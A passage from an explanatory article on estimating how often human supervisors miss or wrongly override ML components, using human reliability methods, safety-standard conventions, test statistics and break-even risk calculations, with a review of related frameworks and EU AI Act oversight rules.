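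To set up such a rule, the hospital needs error rates for both the AI and the radiologists on each type of case, and it has to keep checking them because a software update can change which types the AI gets wrong most often. It could do both by having radiologists read a random sample of mammograms without the AI's output. But missed cancers are rare. At the Swedish trial's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 10,000 women would contain about 15, too few to give a reliable error rate for each type. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results if they record the software version and classify cases the same way.

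## Estimating how often a supervisor will fail

The radiologist's 25% for *m* and 0.5% for *w* were invented. For a real supervisor, an engineer can predict the two probabilities from a description of the task, adopt a conventional figure from a safety standard, or measure them. An engineer can make predictions before the system exists, but they can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Measurements are more trustworthy but take many trials.

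### Predicting errors from the task

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Nuclear engineers developed many of its methods because they needed estimates for emergencies that operators almost never face. An analyst defines the task, takes a base error rate for that kind of task, and adjusts it for conditions such as time, stress and the quality of the displays. If the person has already failed at a related task, the analyst raises the estimate with dependence formulas such as those in THERP.

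A supervisor's failure has to be defined exactly before its probability can be estimated, as in "the operator fails to switch the cooling to manual within ten minutes." A description such as "the operator monitors the reactor" is too vague to have a failure probability.

SPAR-H, a method published by the NRC in 2005, has only two base rates: 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, including a simple decision to act. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to count both parts unless they can justify leaving one out. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and *M* is their product:

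probability of failure = base rate × *M*

With several bad ratings, this can exceed 1. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula:

probability of failure = (base rate × *M*) ÷ (base rate × (*M* − 1) + 1)

Suppose an ML controller sets the flow of coolant to a chemical reactor. It sets the flow too low for an unfamiliar mixture, and no alarm sounds. The operator has been watching screens for hours. She must notice the rising temperature, work out that the controller is at fault and switch to manual control within ten minutes, which is slightly more time than she needs.

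An analyst might rate the problem "moderately complex" (×2) and the display "poor" (×10), because the temperature is on a different screen from the controller's settings. Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, so the analyst rates her fitness "degraded" (×5). The other five factors are nominal (×1). *M* is then 100, and simple multiplication would make failure certain. The corrected formula gives 1 ÷ 1.99 = 0.50 for diagnosis. For the action, only the fitness rating applies, so the result is 0.005. She fails if either part fails:

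*m* = 1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.50

| Situation | Diagnosis | Action | Estimated *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, display rated "missing/misleading" (×50) | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.84 |
| No alarm, display rated "poor" (×10) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| No alarm, display rated "nominal" (×1) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Alarm that identifies the fault, other factors nominal except fitness | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |

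An alarm that identifies the fault cuts *m* from 0.50 to about 0.055, which is useful to know before building the control room. But the first three rows describe the same operator facing the same failure and differ only in one rating, and a reasonable analyst could probably defend any of the three ratings.

For SPAR-H, Whaley and colleagues also suggest never setting the probability of a single failure below 0.00001, because unlikely events that the analysis leaves out would then matter. Their example is heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour.

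### HEART and the accurate machine

The British specialist Jeremy Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in the 1980s. It has more base rates than SPAR-H, from 0.55 for an unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for the easiest. It also lists conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier *E*. The analyst judges what proportion *A* of the maximum effect applies:

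probability of failure = base rate × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

For example, the base error rate for a routine, highly practised task is 0.02. Signals that are hard to pick out from background noise can multiply the error rate by up to 10. If the analyst thinks that 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (10 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 4.6, and the probability of failure is 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.092.

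HEART's lowest base rate, 0.00002, does not fit a person supervising an ML component, although it appears to. It applies to someone who responds to a system command with the help of an automated system that interprets the situation accurately, whereas *m* concerns only the cases in which the ML component is wrong.

HEART and SPAR-H can also give different estimates of how much boredom increases error. HEART multiplies the probability of error by 1.1 for the first half-hour of prolonged inactivity and by 1.05 for each further hour, whereas SPAR-H multiplies it by five when the supervisor's fitness is rated "degraded".

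### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC's staff developed the method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) because analysts were applying human reliability analysis to situations that older methods did not cover. The method divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and the analyst estimates a failure probability for each of these that the task requires. Separate estimates suit supervision well because a supervisor may be poor at noticing an error but good at dealing with it.

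The method has 20 factors. Three of them set the base error rates: how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. The other 17 adjust those rates. The figures come from a database of human errors, which the NRC intends to update with results from simulators.

IDHEAS also calculates the effect of time separately. *P*c is the probability of a mistake in thinking or acting, and *P*t is the probability that the person needs more time than is available:

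probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t)

Suppose the coolant operator needs six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two, and her times follow a bell curve. She will then need more than the ten minutes she has in 2.3% of cases. If *P*c is 10%, her total probability of failure is 1 − 0.90 × 0.977, or about 12%. With SPAR-H, the analyst would instead have accounted for time by choosing one of a few ratings.

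Several bad conditions together also raise the estimate less steeply in IDHEAS than in SPAR-H, because IDHEAS adds the effects of its weights instead of multiplying them. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) reproduces this approach in a simplified model. With a base rate of 0.01, weights of 2, 5 and 10 give a failure probability of 0.50 in SPAR-H, as in the coolant example. In IDHEAS they would multiply the base rate by 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 15, which gives 0.15. The NRC commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for this part of the method.

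NRC staff have also used IDHEAS to re-evaluate some of the most important human failures in their models of existing plants. *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17* (Smith, 2025) reports that the analysts recommended improvements to the method and its guidance.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

Two large studies compared such predictions with the performance of licensed operators in nuclear simulators. In one, an international study supported by the NRC, 14 crews worked in a simulator in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how they would perform. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who assessed their performance did not see the predictions.

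One task was to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. All 14 crews succeeded in the ordinary version. In a harder version, the radiation readings that help to reveal the rupture had failed, and seven crews did not complete the task as the study defined it. The operators had the same job and training in both versions, so an error rate for isolating a steam generator means little unless we also know what information the crew had.

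In the American study, more than one team used each method where possible, so the effects of the analysts could be separated from those of the methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes nine teams that predicted the performance of up to four crews on four tasks.

| Difficulty of the task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Very difficult | 4 of 4 |
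| Difficult | 3 of 4 |
| Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 |
| Easy | 0 of 3 |

Most methods ranked the tasks roughly correctly. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Many teams underestimated the failure probability of the hardest task, which is a dangerous error. All the teams recognised the easiest task but disagreed considerably about its failure probability, perhaps because the field has no agreed figure for how often people fail in good conditions.

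There are too few crew results to check the analysts' probabilities closely. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and four failures in four attempts with a rate as low as 47%. The results can show that an analyst was wrong to expect the hardest task to be easy, but they can't show that an estimate of 0.001 for an easy task should have been 0.01.

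In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a British test in which 30 assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates were known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, and 38% were within a factor of three.

Analysts using the same method disagree partly because they divide the task into different steps or estimate different times. Liao and colleagues add that some analysts count the chance that an operator will correct an early mistake, while others leave it out to be cautious. Studying the scenario in more detail usually improved the analysts' understanding, but not necessarily their estimates.

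For a supervisor, a factor of ten can be the difference between an *m* of 5% and an *m* of 50%. The analysis is more useful for comparing two designs, such as a control room with an alarm and one without, because some of the analyst's mistakes will affect both estimates in the same way.

### The usual allowance for answering an alarm

Process engineers often use a conventional limit instead of a detailed prediction. In layer-of-protection analysis, they list the safeguards against an accident and assign each a probability of failure on demand. The usual figure for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1, so the operator can reduce the estimated accident frequency at most tenfold.

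This figure applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, or on another safeguard that the analysis has already counted. Someone must always be there to hear the alarm, know what specific action to take, and have a written procedure, training and enough time to act, often at least ten minutes. The plant must also test the alarm and keep records.

The limit is related to a rule in IEC 61511, the process-industry safety standard (second edition 2016, amended 2017). The rule credits the ordinary control system, which often carries the alarms, with at most a tenfold risk reduction as a protection layer. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, allows a lower failure probability, 0.01, where the operator has several indications of the problem and more than 24 hours to respond.

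The 0.1 limit on the probability of failure applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the valve, not only to the operator. If the sensor and alarm together fail three times in 100 and the valve fails twice in 100, the operator can fail only about five times in 100 before the total exceeds the limit.

The coolant operator with no alarm would get no credit under this convention. Adding an alarm would not be enough if it used the same temperature sensor as the ML controller, since a false reading could cause the controller to make an error and also keep the alarm from sounding.

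### Controllability in cars

Car makers use a different convention. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they estimate how many drivers or other people at risk could avoid harm if a system malfunctioned. The second edition (2018) has four classes for this estimate.

| Class | Meaning | Share of people usually able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
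| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The class helps determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, from level A to level D, the strictest. For a potentially fatal malfunction that could arise in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Overestimating the driver therefore loosens the requirements for the electronics, much as Boeing's assumptions about pilots did for the 737 MAX.

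ISO 26262 assumes that drivers are fit to drive, properly trained and obeying the law, which excludes the Uber operator in Tempe, who was watching television. A controllability class based on people who are already steering also does not apply to people who have been sitting in a self-driving car for an hour.

The standard covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. An ML component that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian belongs mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022). This division is awkward for estimating *m* because the driver has to handle both kinds of failure and may find the second much harder to notice.

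### Measuring misses with planted faults

The most direct way to measure *m* is to give supervisors errors on purpose and count how many they miss. Airports do this with images of weapons. A hospital could collect scans that its tool had misread during testing, mix them into the radiologist's normal work without telling her which they were, and keep her decisions on them from affecting patient care. If she missed 50 of 200 planted errors, the estimate of *m* would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32%.

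Estimating *w* requires correct outputs instead, and many more of them. If she spoils five of 1,000 correct readings, the estimate is 0.5%, with an interval from about 0.16% to 1.2%. The better tool reads 9,950 of 10,000 scans correctly, so she might spoil anywhere from 16 to 116 of those readings. Because the tool makes only 50 dangerous errors, even 1,000 test cases are too few to show whether she does more good than harm.

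Frequent planted errors make a supervisor more suspicious than she is in ordinary work, so the test can understate *m*. Designers also tend to plant errors that they recognise as errors, but the dangerous ones may be those nobody has thought of. Planting the component's own past errors helps, although the hospital must already have discovered them. The mix of easy and difficult errors should match the mix in ordinary work.

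Engineers cannot safely make an automated car miss a pedestrian on a public road to test whether its supervisor will step in. In a simulator, they can stage this failure and repeat it with different people. But participants know they are in a study and usually expect something to happen, and nobody will die if they respond slowly. An hour-long experiment also cannot reproduce the boredom of a thousand uneventful shifts.

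### What service logs leave out

Logs from normal operation avoid these artificial conditions, but they record interventions much more completely than misses. Suppose a hospital's log contains 40 dangerous errors that a radiologist corrected and ten that she missed, which the hospital discovered when patients returned with symptoms. The estimate of *m* is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. If she missed another ten that nobody discovered, the true figure is 20 ÷ 60 = 33%.

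The hospital could look for the errors she missed by having someone recheck a random sample of the outputs she accepted. With the better tool and an *m* of 40%, this second person would find only about two missed dangerous errors in every 1,000 scans. Checking more of the cases on which another model disagrees would find errors faster, but the hospital would have to weight the results to allow for how it chose the cases.

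The log also needs to contain the machine's original output, the supervisor's decision and, once it is known, the right answer. Without the right answer, we can't tell whether an override was a rescue or should count towards *w*.

### Thirty clean trials

A supervisor who makes no mistakes in a test has not shown that she makes none. If her true miss probability is *m*, the probability of catching all the errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which such a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

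(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *m*, the solution is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a miss | What they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | *m* below about 0.1 |
| 300 | *m* below about 0.01 |
| 3,000 | *m* below about 0.001 |

Thirty trials without a missed error support only the tenfold risk reduction that process engineers usually allow anyway. If the supervisor misses one error, supporting the same claim takes 46 trials. A plant that stages one fault a month would need two and a half years to complete 30 trials, and by then the developers may have replaced the ML component several times.

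In ISO 26262, class C2, "normally controllable", means that at least 90% of drivers would cope. The standard accepts a test in which all of 20 drivers cope as support for this class. By the formula, 20 successes show only that at least 86% of drivers would cope. Demonstrating 90% takes 29 drivers without a failure, and demonstrating the 99% for class C1 takes 299. In practice, companies have to supplement such tests with expert judgement.

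The trials must also be independent. Suppose one operator in ten never checks the machine, while the others always do, so *m* is 10% on average. A company that tests three operators ten times each has a 73% chance of picking three who check, and will then record 30 clean trials. If it tests 30 different operators once each, the chance of missing the problem is 4%.

### Why figures from conventional plant may not carry over

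Most of the evidence behind SPAR-H and IDHEAS comes from people working with conventional equipment. The crews in the simulator studies knew something was wrong because alarms were sounding, and they had written procedures for that kind of emergency. An ML component can be wrong while every display looks normal, and there may be no procedure for the error because nobody foresaw it.

Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, distinguishes three ways a detection system can fail. It can overlook a hazard, classify it wrongly or fail to pass on a warning. In one example, a ship's system mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up. A supervisor on the bridge would then have a plausible explanation, which may be harder to overcome than having none. The closest case in the simulator studies is probably the ruptured steam generator with missing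 radiation readings, in which half the crews failed.

None of the eight SPAR-H factors directly covers how convincing a wrong output is or how long the machine has been right. Analysts could stretch "complexity" or "displays" to include these, but would probably do so by different amounts. The factors also don't allow for the rise in *m* when a software update leaves only the machine's subtler mistakes.

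The methods are even weaker at estimating *w*. Analysts traditionally start from a machine failure and estimate whether the operator responds to it. To estimate *w*, they would have to start from a working machine and list the reasons a person might interfere, which is much more open-ended.

### Attempts to adapt the methods

Researchers have started to work on these gaps, mostly for new kinds of nuclear reactor with more automation. Radziszewski and Sakurahara searched for microreactor studies published from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error. They found eight references. Only one used a formal method of human reliability analysis, and it used just the base rates from SPAR-H.

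They then calculated how much uncertainty thin data would add to an IDHEAS estimate. The calculation starts with a wide range of values for each base rate and weight, and narrows the range as it takes in more observations. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the estimate was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. Where a condition had fewer than three data entries, the ratio could reach 5 to 10.

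These results are preliminary and come from synthetic data designed to resemble the IDHEAS database. The ratios also assume that the observations are relevant to the new task. A thousand observations of operators answering alarms could produce a very narrow range for *m* that is still wrong for silent failures.

Another project replaces some of the analyst's judgement with recorded behaviour. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) logged how people used a simulated digital control room, including their clicks, cursor movements and the time they took. Their software flags steps where people often make errors or take unusually long. It also looks for controls with confusingly similar names, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown".

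This could help designers find bad screens, and perhaps some causes of wrongful interventions. It is less suited to misses, because an operator who accepts a plausible wrong output may click nothing and take no extra time. Her log then looks the same as that of an operator who correctly left the machine alone. The researchers would need to know when the machine was wrong to tell the two apart, for example because they had planted the error.

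Language models can also do the analysis itself. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write accident scenarios and apply IDHEAS to them, and two experts in the method reviewed the work. Automating this work could let analysts compare many more designs. But expert review cannot establish that the probabilities are right, because experts using the same method disagree by up to a factor of ten.

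Engineers can combine a prediction with their own test results in the way that Radziszewski and Sakurahara combine data. Suppose an engineer initially estimates *m* at 0.1 and gives that estimate the weight of ten trials with one miss. After 30 real trials without a miss, the combined estimate is 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025. If the initial estimate came from operators answering alarms and the new errors set off no alarm, the estimate describes a different task. She should give it less weight and make sure that the 30 real trials include errors of the new kind.

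## Weighing the supervisor's benefit against the added risk

With estimates of *q*, *m* and *w*, an engineer can compare the risk per demand with and without a supervisor. If the machine works alone, the risk is *q*. If a supervisor oversees every demand, a hazardous outcome can come about in three ways. The supervisor may miss a machine error, spoil a correct output or give an attacker a way in. With *a* as the added risk from such attacks:

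risk with a supervisor = *qm* + (1 − *q*)*w* + *a*

The supervisor makes the system safer if this total is less than *q*. Subtracting *qm* from both sides gives the break-even condition:

*q*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *q*)*w* + *a*

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the harm the supervisor adds. For the radiologist, with *m* at 25%, *w* at 0.5% and no attacks, the two sides are equal when the tool is dangerously wrong on about 66 scans in 10,000. The hospital's first tool was dangerously wrong more often than that, and its better one less often.

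### Three invented cases

The table applies the formula to 10 million demands, with *a* set to zero. All the inputs are invented.

| Case | *q* | *m* | *w* | Hazardous outcomes, machine alone | Hazardous outcomes with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervisor checks everything | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,999 |
| 2. Better machine, supervisor checks everything | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,030 |
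| 3. Better machine, supervisor consulted on request | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 100 | 54 |

In the first case, the supervisor misses 1,000 of the machine's 10,000 errors and spoils 999 correct outputs. The risk falls about fivefold.

The second machine makes only 100 errors. The supervisor catches 70 of them but spoils 1,000 correct outputs, so supervision raises the risk about tenfold. If a company replaced the first machine with the second and kept the supervisor, the machine would be 100 times more reliable, but the total risk would only halve. Improving the machine further would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from the supervisor.

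The third case has the same machine and the same person, but the machine consults the person only when it detects a possible problem. It sends a request for 80% of its errors and 1% of its correct outputs:

0.2*q* + 0.8*qm* + 0.01(1 − *q*)*w* ≈ 0.000002 + 0.0000024 + 0.000001 = 0.0000054

Of the 100 errors, 20 never reach the supervisor because they trigger no request, and the supervisor misses another 24. The supervisor also sees about 100,000 correct outputs and introduces errors into ten of them. That makes 54 hazardous outcomes, compared with 100 from the machine alone.

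This arrangement works because the supervisor sees most of the errors but few of the correct outputs. It depends on the machine detecting its own difficulties, which machine-learning components often do badly. If only 20% of the errors triggered a request, the total would be 96, hardly better than having no supervisor. Below about 14%, the supervisor would do more harm than good.

The assumed *m* of 0.3 may also be too low. Only about one request in 1,250 involves a machine error, so a supervisor may get used to answering without looking closely.

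### Unequal harms and shared difficulties

The break-even condition treats every hazardous outcome as equally bad. In the second case, the supervisor prevents 70 machine errors but makes 1,000 wrongful interventions. Checking everything is still worthwhile if a machine error is more than about 14 times as harmful as a wrongful intervention. That could be true of a vehicle whose own errors cause high-speed collisions while its supervisor's errors cause bumps at walking pace.

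To include severity, an engineer multiplies each term by the average harm associated with it. A supervisor who brakes too late to avoid a collision may still make it less severe, but a simple count of misses leaves out this benefit. An attacker may increase the average harm for *a* by choosing the most harmful moment.

Dependence mainly affects the first term, *qm*. Suppose the supervisor misses 10% of errors in clear-weather tests (*m* = 0.1), but half of the first machine's errors occur in fog, where the supervisor misses 60%. The supervisor then misses 500 errors in clear weather and 3,000 in fog. With the 999 spoiled outputs, the total is about 4,500 instead of 1,999. The supervisor still reduces the risk, but only about twofold. Where conditions differ this much, the engineer should calculate the risk for each condition and add the results, as in the case-by-case model of breast screening.

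### Which input decides the answer

None of the inputs is known exactly, so the table changes one at a time, holding the others fixed, to show how wrong each would have to be to reverse the decision.

| Input | Case 1: supervisor stops helping if | Case 2: supervisor starts helping if | Case 3: supervisor stops helping if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | no value is low enough | it rises from 0.3 to 0.88 |
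| *w* | it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0009 | it falls from 0.0001 to 0.000007 | it rises from 0.0001 to 0.00056 |
| *a* | it rises from 0 to 0.0008 | it is already zero | it rises from 0 to 0.0000046 |

In the second case, measuring *m* more precisely would not help the decision, because even a supervisor who caught every machine error would prevent only 100 hazardous outcomes and cause 1,000. The decision depends on *w*. By the rule used earlier for clean trials, showing that *w* is below 0.000007 would take about 430,000 correct outputs with none spoiled.

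A ninefold error in either *m* or *w* would wipe out the benefit even in the first case, which looks safer. Predictions from human reliability analysis can be wrong by a factor of ten. An engineer who has only these predictions shouldn't be confident of even a fivefold improvement, and should at least test *m* with planted errors.

In the third case, the result is sensitive to attacks. The next table gives the number of hazardous outcomes in 10 million demands for different values of *a* and *m*. The machine alone produces 100 of them.

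| *a* | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.3 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 54 | 70 |
| 0.000001 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.000005 | 88 | 104 | 120 |
| 0.00001 | 138 | 154 | 170 |

At every *m*, the supervisor helps in the first two rows and does harm in the last. The value of *m* changes the decision only in the third row. Training the supervisor to catch more errors would therefore be a poor use of money until someone had assessed the security of the connection.

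In a fleet that handles 10 million demands a year, one successful attack every ten years would be enough to bring *a* to 0.00001 if each attack produced 1,000 hazardous outputs before anyone stopped it. Limiting how many vehicles one account can command may reduce *a* as much as making the account harder to steal.

### Alternatives to checking everything

British safety law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Showing that a supervisor is better than nothing isn't enough if another arrangement would reduce the risk further for the same money. Adelard applies the same test to the ML component, which has to be preferable to a conventional system or to people doing the job.

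The table compares some alternatives for the better machine in 10 million demands, again ignoring attacks. The extra assumptions are invented too.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Hazardous outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor checks everything | As in case 2 | 1,030 |
| No supervisor | None | 100 |
| Supervisor can only stop the machine | *m* rises to 0.4, *w* falls to 0.000001 | 50 |
| Automatic monitor replaces the supervisor | It stops half of the errors and one correct output in 1,000; one needless stop in 1,000 is hazardous | 60 |
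| Machine works in fewer conditions, with no supervisor | The excluded 5% of demands had caused half of the errors | 50, plus any harm on the excluded demands |

With these figures, removing the supervisor is the cheapest option and far better than checking everything. But the calculation covers only correcting outputs. A supervisor may also call an ambulance, move a stranded car or report an attack, and someone else would have to take over those jobs.

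Narrowing the supervisor's authority makes wrongful interventions less harmful. This approach suits machines that can stop safely, so it might work for a warehouse robot but not for an airliner. The supervisor also can no longer steer the system around an obstacle, which is why the table assumes a higher *m*.

An automatic monitor doesn't get bored, but it can stop the system needlessly. Adelard warns that such stops can cancel the benefit of an ML system meant to detect faults earlier. To set up a monitor, engineers have to know the regions in which the system is safe and in which it works effectively, then keep normal operation inside both. For an ML component, the region of effective operation may contain isolated failures that no test has found.

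Restricting the machine's operating conditions prevents errors instead of trying to catch them. Engineers could allow only inputs they have already tested, but Adelard points out that this gives up much of the advantage of machine learning, which is its ability to handle new inputs. Someone may also still have to handle the excluded demands. If people handle those 500,000 demands by hand, they must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 for the restriction to reduce the total risk.

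Adelard also describes reversing the roles, so that a person makes the decision and the ML component raises an alert when its output differs from theirs. The person still makes the final decision. This could work well for monotonous tasks in which people are accurate but occasionally slip, though they may take less care if they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

Combining two alternatives will usually save less than their separate results suggest. If most of the errors the monitor can catch occur in fog, and the company has already stopped operating in fog, the monitor will have few errors left to catch.

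### A framework that leaves out the supervisor's own errors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for deciding how much to automate:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*]

*F* is a system failure, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of the harm, and *A* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The first factor corresponds to *q*. The second is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation, which corresponds to *m* when a supervisor is the only safeguard. The third is the average loss when harm occurs.

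The level of automation is the highest of three scores: how much decision-making authority the system has, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect its failures. Because only the highest score counts, an easy override can't make up for failures that nobody notices.

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only if the machine fails. This sets both *w* and *a* to zero and reduces the break-even condition to *q*(1 − *m*) > 0, which any supervisor who ever catches an error meets. The formula can therefore show that a supervisor costs too much, but not that the supervisor makes the system more dangerous. For the second invented case, it would give 30 hazardous outcomes instead of 1,030.

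The omission matters in their example of a bank that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of the failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human reviewers reduce that share to 15% and the loss to $225,000. After subtracting $100,000 for the reviewers, the bank is $950,000 better off. But if the reviewers also turn 19 of the 970 correct decisions, about 2%, into wrong ones, and each costs the same $50,000, the bank loses the entire gain.

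They also assume that the machine's failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. They acknowledge that this may be wrong. For example, a company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly. A supervisor's presence could have the opposite effect. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off testing and improvements because they expect people to catch the defects. In the first invented case, if having a supervisor led a company to release a machine with a *q* of 0.009 instead of 0.001, the supervisor's benefit would disappear.

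There is little evidence for the framework. The framework's main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after new software reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah estimate that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, use 0.9 for the probability that a failure leads to harm, and calculate that the software had a 98% chance of failing. But we can't tell how likely a loss was from its size, because a failure with a 1% chance of happening would also have cost $440 million.

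Using assumed probabilities, the paper estimates that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. It concludes that the firm should have shifted its spending towards oversight, although these figures favour testing unless testing costs much more than oversight.

Srivastava and Sah leave real validation to future work. They estimate that it would require data on more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, as well as the number of systems in use. They also propose that every incident report record the level of automation at the time of the failure. This would be useful even if the formula fails validation, especially if the reports also recorded whether the supervisor had caused the harm.

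### Recording assumptions about people

An estimate of *m* or *w* applies to particular people, working under particular conditions with one version of the machine. Any of these can change after a company has approved the system. Adelard's report for the ONR describes a risk process in four phases, which the table applies to the remote assistants of a driverless fleet. (The examples are not Adelard's.)

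| Phase | What analysts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what belongs to the system | Include the assistants' screens, shifts and training as well as the cars |
| Modelling | Describe the system from several viewpoints | List the steps in answering a question, and who can send which commands |
| Hazard identification | Challenge each step and each flow of information with standard prompts | Consider an answer that comes late or that concerns a different car |
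| Acceptance and monitoring | Judge the risks and decide when to repeat the analysis | Repeat it after a software update, or if each assistant gets more requests |

The scoping phase may matter most for supervisors, because analysts who include only the technology treat the supervisor as an outside safeguard and assume it will work. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, criticise existing approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the final barrier. The three, who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, would include AI in the analysis of safety barriers that oil and gas companies already carry out.

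Ringstad and colleagues treat an AI application that shuts down equipment by itself as a barrier. An application that helps an operator work out what is wrong affects how well the operator does a safety task, so an engineer shouldn't count the operator and the AI as two barriers and multiply their failure probabilities. Ringstad and colleagues have not yet turned this approach into practical tools.

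Engineers can record the results in a safety argument. The templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory break it down into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim without justification counts as an assumption. The templates also include "defeaters", which are written reasons to doubt the argument.

Suppose a company claims that its assistants catch at least 90% of the machine errors referred to them, because they caught all 30 in a test. An "undercutting" defeater is a reason to doubt that this evidence supports the claim.

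| Undercutting defeater | Test |
|---|---|
| The assistants knew it was a test | Plant errors during ordinary shifts |
| The errors came from an older software version | Repeat the test with errors from the current version |
| The test took place at a quiet time | Compare results at different workloads |

A "rebutting" defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. If service records later show that the assistants missed eight of 40 errors, the company has to withdraw the 90% claim and use an *m* of about 20%.

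The system doesn't necessarily have to change when an assumption does. In the first invented case, the supervisor would still be well worth having at an *m* of 20%, since the break-even value is 90%. Engineers could write the break-even value beside each assumption, so that anyone reviewing the records knows which changes are urgent. A small rise in *w* might need more attention than a doubling of *m*.

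The method can't guarantee that anyone will think of the right doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-argument to the claim, which works best if the person building it has no stake in the project. They also consider it an open research question how to calculate the confidence that remains after engineers have dealt with the doubts. Someone has to judge whether the answers are good enough, and people who need the system approved may be too easily satisfied.

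### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many with safety functions. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant mainly for risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

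The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

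Article 14 sets no maximum for *m* or *w* and does not require a company to show that its overseers reduce the total risk. Its approach to automation bias, which is to make overseers aware of it, also looks weak. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, traces the problem to technical design and organisations as well as to users, and awareness addresses only the users. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained in judging AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

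The requirements are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes when and where Article 14 applies but not its wording. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
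|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, possibly with exceptions |
| AI in products such as cars and aircraft | Not directly |
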